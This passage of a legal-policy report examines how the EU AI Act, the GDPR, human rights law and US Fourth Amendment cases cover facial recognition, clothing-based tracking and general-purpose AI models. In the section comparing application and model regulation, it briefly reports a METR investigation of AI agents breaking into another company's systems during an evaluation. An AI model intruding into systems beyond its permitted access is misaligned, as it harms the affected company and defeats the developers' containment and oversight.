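A network like Project NOLA would be only partly covered. The ban would apply to a bar that ran face recognition on its own customers, but it excludes private residences, and a camera on a house could watch the pavement outside. A public street may not count as a place of public accommodation, which is defined as a place or service that offers the public things like goods, lodging and transport. If the cameras only sent pictures to an office where the software did the matching, the operator could also argue that it was not using the technology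 "in" the bar.

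## Systems with no single use: the EU high-risk list and general-purpose AI

Portland's ordinances, like most of the laws described so far, are written for cases where someone has installed software for recognising faces. A general chat model with camera input can translate a menu, summarise a contract and sometimes name the person in a photograph, though its maker may not have built it specifically for any of these tasks. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by the use their provider intends, but it also has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

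### Eight areas and a closed list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic or the water supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Selecting applicants, managing staff |
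| Essential services | Deciding on benefits, scoring a person's credit, pricing life insurance |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, assessing the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and border control | Assessing the risk a traveller poses, examining visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is listed. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so the law enforcement entries don't cover its system, even though the people it flags may be investigated. Similarly, the list covers credit scoring for people but not for companies.

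The Commission can add a use to the list through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects. But Article 7 allows this only within the eight existing areas, and only for uses at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a ninth area or a new ban would need new legislation. The Commission must review the list every year.

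### The provider decides what the system is for

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents are the evidence of that purpose. Two companies could therefore sell identical software that falls into different classes. Foreseeable misuse does not affect the class, because the Act defines it as use outside the intended purpose.

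Most entries in the Annex III list contain the words "intended to be used". The entry for remote biometric identification doesn't, but it also depends on purpose, because Article 3(41) defines such a system as one "for the purpose of identifying natural persons".

This approach lets a provider work out its duties before selling anything, but the provider also writes the documents that decide those duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to prevent providers from abusing this. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertising promotes that use.

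This is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a provider that never mentions hiring has not specified hiring as a use. But Article 25 refers to general-purpose systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", which implies that some can be. The Court of Justice may have to decide which reading is correct.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid some uses in words close to the Act's bans, such as inferring emotions at work. But for employment, education and credit, they forbid only the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". A recruiter who asks the model to rank applicants and then checks the ranking appears to comply. Under the draft guidelines, however, human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the high-risk list. So if hiring with human review is an allowed use, the chat system could count as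 high-risk.

OpenAI could reply that it also forbids profiling and classifying people by personal traits, which may rule out most ranking of applicants, or it could rewrite the policy. If the Commission keeps this part of the draft, the easiest response for any provider is to prohibit every use on the high-risk list in all its documents, which shifts responsibility to whoever ignores the prohibition.

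### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system is intended for one of four limited roles:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group
- improving the result of finished human work, such as flagging contradictions in a report
- detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marking
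- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim

The exemption is meant for software that does not materially influence a decision. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot. A provider also cannot split a hiring system into small modules and exempt each one, because the European Commission would assess them together. It would do the same for a group of AI agents working towards a high-risk purpose.

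A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples, software that checks whether hiring decisions depart from a company's past pattern might qualify, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database before selling it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration, but legislators kept a shorter version. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* justifies this on the grounds that registration is crucial for public accountability. Regulators can ask for the provider's assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

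### When someone else changes the purpose

Article 25 transfers a provider's duties to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a staffing agency uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking applicants, the agency becomes the tool's provider and has to document and test a system whose main component it cannot inspect.

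A July 2026 amendment gives such companies some help. The new text, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the original provider to share technical documents, explain known failures and allow access for testing. The provider has none of these duties if it "has clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that rules out high-risk uses can therefore stay out of the high-risk class and also avoid having to help a company that ignores the restriction. Another part of Article 25 still requires a supplier whose model is used in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access it will provide.

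The law is less clear when nobody builds anything. An employer can paste 50 CVs into an ordinary chat window and ask for the best five. The employer has used the system for a listed purpose, but has arguably not modified its "intended purpose", which the provider's documents define. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

### Asking a chat model who is in a photograph

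Suppose someone photographs a stranger in a café and asks a chat model who it is. The stranger is plainly not actively involved, so whether this is remote biometric identification depends on the system's purpose and on whether it uses a reference database. Whether there is a database depends on how the model finds the answer:

| How the model finds the name | Does it use a database of biometric data? | Is it remote biometric identification? |
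|---|---|---|
| It reads a name badge or caption | No | No |
| It recognises the face from its training | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| It matches the face with indexed pictures from the web | Yes | Yes, if the provider intends this use |

A user may not be able to tell whether a model identified someone by comparing faces or from other clues in a picture. OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes models, now retired, that could crop a picture and search the web while working out an answer. A model like that could read a café's name from a window and run a text search for its staff, which involves no biometric data. If it instead ran an image search that compared faces, the indexed pictures would count as a reference database under the draft guidelines.

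Recognition that a model learns in training is harder to classify. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) tested it on 500 celebrities with several models. One of them, CLIP, learned from captioned pictures and, like text-to-image person search, compares images and text as lists of numbers. The researchers turned each celebrity's name into phrases such as "a photo of" that person, then picked the name whose numbers were closest to those of the face. CLIP had no collection of labelled faces to search, yet up to 88.7% of first choices were correct, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

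The stronger argument is that the model itself is not a reference database. The Commission says that identification requires a comparison with every record that holds biometric references, and a trained model has no separate records. However, the Commission also accepts that a reference database can be a "transformation" of templates taken from the internet, and one could argue that a model trained on captioned faces is similar. If a court accepts the first argument, a system that names people using what it learned in training falls outside the definition, which was written for systems that look people up, even though the effect on the person in the picture is the same.

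For now, this mostly affects famous people. The test asked the system to pick a celebrity's name from a list of 500, which is much easier than naming a stranger. The ability also varies a lot between models. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the open model InternVL3.5 recognised only two of the celebrities tested.

General models have also been worse than specialised software at deciding whether two pictures show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested open models on thousands of pairs, half of which matched. The best model averaged 81.1% correct, against 97.3% for a dedicated face recognition system and 50% for guessing. Licence restrictions prevented the researchers from testing commercial models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems today.

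A model may be able to do a task that it refuses to do. In an example from *FaceXBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well models understand faces, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "I don't know who this person is" when asked to choose a celebrity's name from four options. Two years earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-4's image feature could identify public figures, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. The company held back face recognition partly because some places require consent for using biometric data. GPT-4o may therefore have answered as it did because it was trained to decline.

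The Act formally classifies a system only by its intended purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a use that the provider has not consistently excluded counts as intended if it is feasible and foreseeable. OpenAI's policies forbid face recognition databases made without consent and live remote identification in public. They have no specific rule about naming one person in a photograph, only a general ban on compromising other people's privacy. A model that reliably declines to name people makes that use less feasible, so what the model can and will do also affects its class.

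The Act puts no duties on the person who took the photograph, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons. A stalker who gets a name this way does not break the Act, though other laws may apply. If a police officer asked the same question at work, and the system counted as remote biometric identification, the police force would have to follow the Act's rules on recorded searches once those rules take effect. The force might also take on a provider's duties by giving the system a new purpose.

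### How well companies classify their own systems

Before the Act became law, the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 systems under the draft rules. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of these systems could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

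The result counts against Schuett's view that application-based definitions are precise. But the sample was not random, and the test came before the final wording of Article 6(3), so the 40% does not measure how many systems are unclear now. Companies also had to wait for guidelines, which the Commission was supposed to publish by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). It released a draft on 19 May, and the part on Annex III runs to almost 150 pages. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects the final version by the end of 2026 (*Draft high-risk guidelines*).

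New York City leaves employers to judge for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The definition covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that describes the score as one of several equally weighted factors is therefore outside the law.

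For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell which, since an employer need not explain a decision that the law doesn't apply to it.

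Official enforcement did not fill the gap. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the New York State Comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement department had reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. These were not confirmed violations, but the difference suggests that even the regulator had trouble applying the definition or did not look carefully.

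The EU's rules improve on New York's by requiring a provider that relies on Article 6(3) to leave a public record. But a provider that concludes its system has no listed purpose doesn't have to register it. The EU could then have the same problem as New York, with no way to distinguish systems the law doesn't cover from systems whose providers ignored it.

### How general-purpose models got their own chapter

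The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses and had no rules for models without a particular use. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. The Council's position of December 2022 would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT by then, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for separate duties on the models behind such products.

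In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, preferring codes of conduct. Generative AI was still an obstacle to agreement in the final talks that December, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The negotiators agreed on rules that have applied since August 2025.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

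A provider can estimate the computation used to train a model before release, without predicting what anyone will do with the model. But computation is a rough measure of ability, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, which concern how companies manage risk. For example, a company that follows the code must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies should interpret this commitment and provides a checklist.

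These rules close one gap in the list of uses, because a model's maker can now have duties even if the model has no high-risk purpose. They do little about the photograph in the café. The code requires companies to address four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company could manage all four well and still sell a model that identifies strangers from photographs.

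### Two new bans

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which added bans on AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

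The bans depend on more than the provider's stated purpose. A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a system without adequate safeguards if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of that system. This second rule applies to general image generators, whatever purpose the provider states. Users break the ban only if they make the material deliberately.

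*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Providers may still develop the ability to generate images. A similar rule on face identification would depend on whether a chat model predictably names strangers and whether its safeguards reliably stop it. That would avoid the argument over whether a trained model is a database, but someone would have to decide how reliable a safeguard must be, which is harder than checking a system's marketing material.

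### How long it took to add a missing use

Software that makes fake nude pictures existed years before the EU banned it. In June 2019 the news site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that made them from photographs of women. The original Act required people to label deepfakes but did not ban this use.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Motherboard reports on DeepNude | June 2019 |
| Commission proposes the AI Act | April 2021 |
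| The Act enters into force without the bans | 1 August 2024 |
| Commission proposes amendments, still without the bans | 19 November 2025 |
| Parliament adopts the amended text | 16 June 2026 |
| Council adopts it | 29 June 2026 |
| The amendment enters into force | 27 July 2026 |
| The bans apply | 2 December 2026 |

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) gives the dates of the two votes. The bans began to apply about seven and a half years after the report on DeepNude, 28 months after the Act entered into force, and 378 days after the Commission proposed the amendments.

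The 378 days are probably a poor guide to how long it will take to add the next missing use. Legislators added the bans to a bill already in progress, so the bans themselves took less than 378 days. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU fast-tracked the bill so that it could postpone the high-risk duties before they began on 2 August 2026. A ban proposed on its own would have no such deadline. The subject also made the bans easier to pass, since few politicians would defend these uses, whereas police forces and companies would defend many kinds of face or object search.

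Even for uses on the list, protection can be slow. The same amendment postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. Article 111 also exempts many systems on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly.

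### Should the law regulate applications or models?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued in his newsletter *The Batch* in June 2024 that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave the technology alone. He was criticising SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of very large models. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that it makes more sense to regulate the finished product, because the motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it.

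Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The same email asking someone to open an attachment may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. A model trained to refuse to write anything that could be used for fraud would be useless for office work.

This argument works well for face recognition, where the same comparison can unlock a phone or identify a protester. It also explains why a law on hiring software should bind employers, who know how much weight they give a score. It is weaker when many applications share a fault that only the model's maker can correct. If a general image model makes sexual pictures of real people on request, the maker can add one safeguard that covers every app built on it, while regulators would have to find each app. The July 2026 bans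 also address Ng's worry about impossible guarantees, because they require makers of general systems to take reasonable precautions, not to prevent all misuse.

A second reply is that a model can cause some harm before anyone puts it to a listed use. Unlike an electric motor, which does nothing until someone installs it, a model can act while its developer is still testing it. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a case in August 2026 in which AI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. The AI Act's rules on uses offer little protection at that stage, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Ordinary laws against computer intrusion may still apply, but they don't specify how a developer should contain a model during a test.

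Rules based on what a model can do have the opposite problem, because they can cover far more than the danger that prompted them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. In November, the libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill would cover systems people already use.

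The objection is serious if the aim is to stop superintelligence, since millions of people use current models for ordinary work, but less so if the sponsors think current models are already too close to it. A ban on precursors is supposed to apply early, so some overlap with existing systems is hard to avoid. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) a priority for the next Congress. Like an application-based definition, that ban would be defined by what developers do with a model. Its drafters would have to decide whether it covers an engineer who asks a chat model to fix a bug in training code.

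## Whether general privacy and surveillance law covers what the named uses miss

Data protection law, human rights law and constitutional limits on police searches apply to surveillance even when no statute names the software. Defenders of narrow definitions can therefore argue that the gaps don't matter much. They are partly right in Europe, where general law covers nearly all the tracking methods that facial recognition laws leave out, though often with weaker duties. Their argument is less convincing for street cameras in the United States. In both places, a contested case usually takes years.

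### Following a red jacket under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to all personal data, biometric or not, and one of its recitals lists "singling out" among the ways to identify someone. Suppose a shopping centre's software follows a customer from camera to camera by their red jacket. The jacket is not biometric data, but the GDPR almost certainly covers the tracking. The software doesn't have the customer's name, but it separates that customer from everyone else, and staff could get the name from a card payment. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *Ryneš* (2014) that camera footage is personal data if it makes a person identifiable.

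A supplier that received only movement records, without the video, would have a better argument that the records are not personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the same court accepted that data without names can be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The shopping centre could hardly make that argument, because it keeps the footage.

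The customer does lose the extra protection that biometric data receive:

| | Following a jacket | Recognising a face |
|---|---|---|
| What a company can rely on | Its "legitimate interests", if the customer's do not outweigh them | Explicit consent or another narrow exception |
| What EU police must show | The processing is necessary for a police task and has a basis in law | The processing is strictly necessary, with extra safeguards |
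| Must a company tell people? | Yes | Yes |
| Must a company assess the risks first? | Yes, for large-scale monitoring of public areas | Yes, for the same monitoring and for large-scale use of biometric data |

British police are subject to a similar distinction under the Data Protection Act 2018.

In *Facial recognition technology in law enforcement*, Simmler and Canova argue that faces deserve special treatment because the software creates a new kind of data from a photograph, a template made for comparison. But person re-identification software does much the same with a picture of the whole body, so this is a weak reason to give people less protection from re-identification. Simmler and Canova also argue that the AI Act does not give police a legal basis for facial recognition, and that police may not use it without one. If so, police still need a sufficiently clear law that authorises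 them to search recordings, because the Act's fairly light rules on such searches do not authorise them.

People may also find it harder to use their rights when a company tracks them by their clothing. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can't tell which records are about a particular person can refuse that person's request to see them, unless the person supplies details that identify the records. A customer, for example, might have to remember what they wore and when they visited.

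### Clearview and the reach of European law

Clearview AI is a good test of general law because it built its face database before the EU specifically banned the practice. Privacy groups complained to regulators in five countries in May 2021, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. They argued that Clearview had no lawful basis for processing either ordinary personal data or biometric data.

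The first of these arguments matters for methods that don't use faces. The Dutch regulator's first finding was that Clearview had no legal basis for processing people's personal data, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's site. That finding rests on Articles 5 and 6 of the GDPR, which apply to every kind of personal data. A company that scraped the web for pictures of people's clothes and sold searches of them would face the same objection.

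In Britain the dispute has been about whether the law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner fined the company £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal cancelled both in October 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*. The judges held that the GDPR's exclusion for activities outside EU law covers matters that member states have reserved for themselves, and does not exempt a private company just because it sells to foreign governments.

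The GDPR applies to a company with no European office if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe, and Britain's version has an equivalent rule. Clearview's software collects pictures automatically, and nobody at the company watches the people in them. The Upper Tribunal decided that this can still be monitoring, because it is enough to collect, sort and store data so that someone can later profile a person. It also decided that the British rule covers a company whose processing relates to its clients' monitoring. Neither point depends on faces, so the rule would probably also cover a foreign company that sold searches of British street footage for people wearing particular clothes.

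The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge to this ruling from 19 to 21 October 2026. The company argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International says Clearview does not claim any state immunity for its own activities, so it must lose if the judges find that it monitors people itself (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Even then, the case would return to the lower tribunal, which would decide whether Clearview broke the law. More than four years after the fine, the courts have considered only whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

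### Collecting the fines

France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview a total of about €96 million, including €5.2 million that France added because the company sent no proof that it had complied with an earlier order. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom, found that Clearview had paid nothing.

Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU for regulators to seize, and no treaty requires American authorities to collect the regulators' fines. Greece sent its decision to its consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive it. Orders to delete data have been no more effective. heise online's *Clearview* explains that each regulator can act only for people in its own country, but Clearview's former chief executive told critics that the company cannot delete French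 residents' data because it cannot tell from a photograph whether someone is French.

Regulators and campaigners have looked for other ways to act against Clearview. An Italian commissioner said in 2025 that he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company formally of Italy's fine, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. The Dutch regulator is examining whether the company's directors are personally liable. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

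Clearview is an extreme case, but regulators also struggle to collect fines from companies with large European offices. By September 2026, Ireland's regulator had received barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines it had imposed, mostly on big technology companies, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable.

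European law has been more effective against Clearview's customers. Sweden's regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch regulator has warned organisations that they could also be penalised. Clearview told the Dutch regulator that it has no customers in the EU. If that is true, general law has largely kept the product off the European market, but it has not removed Europeans' faces from the database. In the United States, the class settlement that would have given Americans in the database a stake in the company has also failed. An appeals court vacated it in 2026 because nobody representing the nationwide class had indicated that they accepted its "meager" benefits.

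### Human rights law and British police

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition, so people who object to it have relied on the European Convention on Human Rights. Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned people in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the scans breached the right to private life, because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force had also failed to assess the risks to people's data properly, or to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges considered the scans proportionate, so police could continue once they had better rules.

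London's Metropolitan Police adopted a policy on live facial recognition in September 2024. It allows police to use the technology at crime hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and in places where missing people may be or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. Shaun Thompson, whom the software had confused with his brother, and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy still let police put cameras almost anywhere busy. The High Court rejected their claim in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*. The judges found that the policy sets clear criteria for watchlists and locations, and that a hotspot depends on crime data, intelligence and the force's experience rather than on how many people walk past.

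The ruling is narrow because Thompson and Carlo did not argue that scanning everyone is disproportionate or bring a claim under equality law. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) criticises this framing for leaving significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

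*Bridges* led police to write rules where they had few, but police can also rewrite them. The right to private life also protects people from software that tracks clothing, since it is not limited to biometric data. But a police force could argue that tracking a jacket is less intrusive than facial recognition and needs fewer safeguards. Surveillance is also harder to challenge when nobody notices it. Thompson learned about his false match because officers stopped him, but someone police tracked by their coat might never find out.

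Human rights law may do more to limit searches of recordings. Russian police used facial recognition on social media pictures and metro footage to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a peaceful one-man protest. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Glukhin v. Russia* that this violated his rights. The case closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples of a use that the AI Act does not prohibit, in which police identify a protest organiser from recordings. A Hungarian whom police identified after a banned march could rely on the judgment. Glukhin himself gained little from it, because Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022.

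### Two Australian shops

Australia's Privacy Act treats face templates as sensitive information, so companies need consent to collect them unless an exception applies. Between 2018 and 2021, the hardware chain Bunnings compared the face of everyone who entered 62 of its stores with a database of people it considered high-risk. The Privacy Commissioner ruled in November 2024 that this was illegal, partly because customers had not consented and the scanning was disproportionate.

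On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the main finding against Bunnings. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* explains that the company could scan faces without consent because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft. The tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly informed customers and had not been open about how it handled their data. According to the OAIC, the regulator's office, the company should also have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

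The discount chain Kmart had lost a similar case before the commissioner in September 2025. It had scanned faces in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to catch refund fraud, and the commissioner found that it had less intrusive ways to do that. The difference in purpose is a sensible reason to treat the shops differently, and a general test can take account of it without a separate rule for each kind of shop. But a retailer can't be sure in advance whether its evidence of crime is strong enough.

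The tribunal in the Bunnings case kept the commissioner's strict legal test and disagreed with the commissioner only on the facts, according to *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* in LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* therefore seems too pessimistic in warning that many retailers will now follow Bunnings.

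The duties to inform people and to be open about data apply to all personal information. If Bunnings had tracked suspected thieves around a store by their clothing, it would have had to meet those duties, but not the consent requirement for sensitive information.

### Silent video and the American wiretap statute

American judges faced an earlier version of this problem with hidden cameras. The 1968 federal wiretap statute set strict conditions for listening to private conversations, but it defined interception as the "aural acquisition" of a communication, so it did not cover silent video.

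In the early 1980s the FBI suspected members of FALN, a Puerto Rican separatist group, of making bombs in Chicago apartments. With a judge's permission, agents hid microphones and television cameras there. The defendants argued that the silent video was illegal because no statute authorised it. In *United States v. Torres* (1984), the Seventh Circuit agreed that the wiretap statute did not cover silent video, but held that judges could authorise it under their general power to issue search warrants.

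That could have left video, which the judges considered at least as intrusive, with less protection than sound. They avoided this by holding that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and requires warrants to be specific, demanded four safeguards that they took from the wiretap statute:

- Investigators must show that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous.
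- The warrant must describe what they may record and which crime they suspect.
- Recording must end when it has served its purpose, and within 30 days unless a judge renews the warrant.
- Investigators must avoid recording things unrelated to the case.

Other federal appeals courts adopted similar rules. Congress still left out silent video when it revised the statute in 1986, so the judges' rules remained necessary.

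*Torres* is the best American evidence that general law can cover what a statute naming one technology leaves out. But the cameras in that case were inside private apartments, where the Fourth Amendment clearly applied. Most of the methods that facial recognition bans don't cover are used in public, where police have traditionally been free to watch.

### From heat sensors to phone records

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house to find lamps used for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they use technology that is not in "general public use" to learn details of a home's interior that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. The rule is not limited to particular devices, so it would probably apply to police who used Wi-Fi signals to identify people through a wall. Its protection could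 shrink as a technology spreads, though, and most homes already have routers, even if they don't have software that recognises people from the signals.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended Fourth Amendment protection beyond the home. The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain at least seven days of a phone's location records from a phone company. It wrote that a person does not "surrender all Fourth Amendment protection by venturing into the public ...", a passage quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026). But the Court said it was not questioning "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras".

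On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a warrant to make Google supply data on phones within 150 metres, then more data on fewer phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The majority disagreed because even two hours of data can reveal private activities. Six justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, and they left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

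EFF takes the ruling to mean that even short-term surveillance of people's movements is a search. That reading is fair for phone location data but less certain for cameras. Police who follow someone in a red jacket through their own street footage don't demand records from anyone, and the Court has not withdrawn what it wrote about security cameras.

Lower courts had already disagreed in 2021 about whether camera surveillance is a search. Baltimore's police had hired a company to photograph most of the city from planes, with each person visible only as a dot. The Fourth Circuit held by eight votes to seven that using the photographs to follow people over several days was a search, because police could work out who the dots were from where they went. The Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Tuggle* that recording 18 months of video from cameras outside a man's house was not a search.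 The Baltimore ruling is the closest precedent for tracking people without identifying their faces, and *Chatrie* strengthens it by rejecting the argument that tracking over a short period does not count as a search. A city with cameras on only some streets could still argue that its cameras record too little of anyone's movements to amount to a search.

The Fourth Amendment also has limits that no ruling on cameras would remove. It restricts only the government, so a shop can track its customers unless another law prevents it. Courts often admit evidence from an illegal search if police relied on a warrant in good faith, so Chatrie's conviction will probably stand.

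### How long the rulings took

The table measures the time from the surveillance, or its start where it lasted for years, to the main ruling.

| Case | Surveillance | Ruling | Approximate delay | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kyllo* | 1992 | 2001 | 9 years | Police need a warrant to scan a home |
| *Chatrie* | 2019 | 2026 | 7 years | Police normally need a warrant, but Google had stopped storing the data centrally |
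| Bunnings | From 2018 | 2026 | 7 years | Scanning allowed, four years after it ended |
| Kmart | From 2020 | 2025 | 5 years | Scanning found illegal, three years after it ended |
| *Glukhin* | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years | A precedent for countries still bound by the Convention |
| *Bridges* | From 2017 | 2020 | Under 3 years | Police had to write better rules |

*Chatrie* and the Bunnings case are prominent disputes, so they probably took longer than most. They still suggest that general law is not a quick substitute for adding a use to a list. The EU took about seven and a half years after the first reports of DeepNude to ban such software, a similar delay.

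The delay does less harm where the duties are clear from the start. A European shopping centre that installs a tool for searching footage by clothing must tell its customers, assess the risks and have a lawful reason, and a cautious one will do so without waiting for a court. In the United States, police who want to search their own street footage the same way often have no comparable duty until a judge rules or a legislature acts. A ban on a named use can work much faster. San Francisco's police dismantled their face-search servers when the city's ban took effect, two months after the Board approved it.

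## Wider definitions and what they cost

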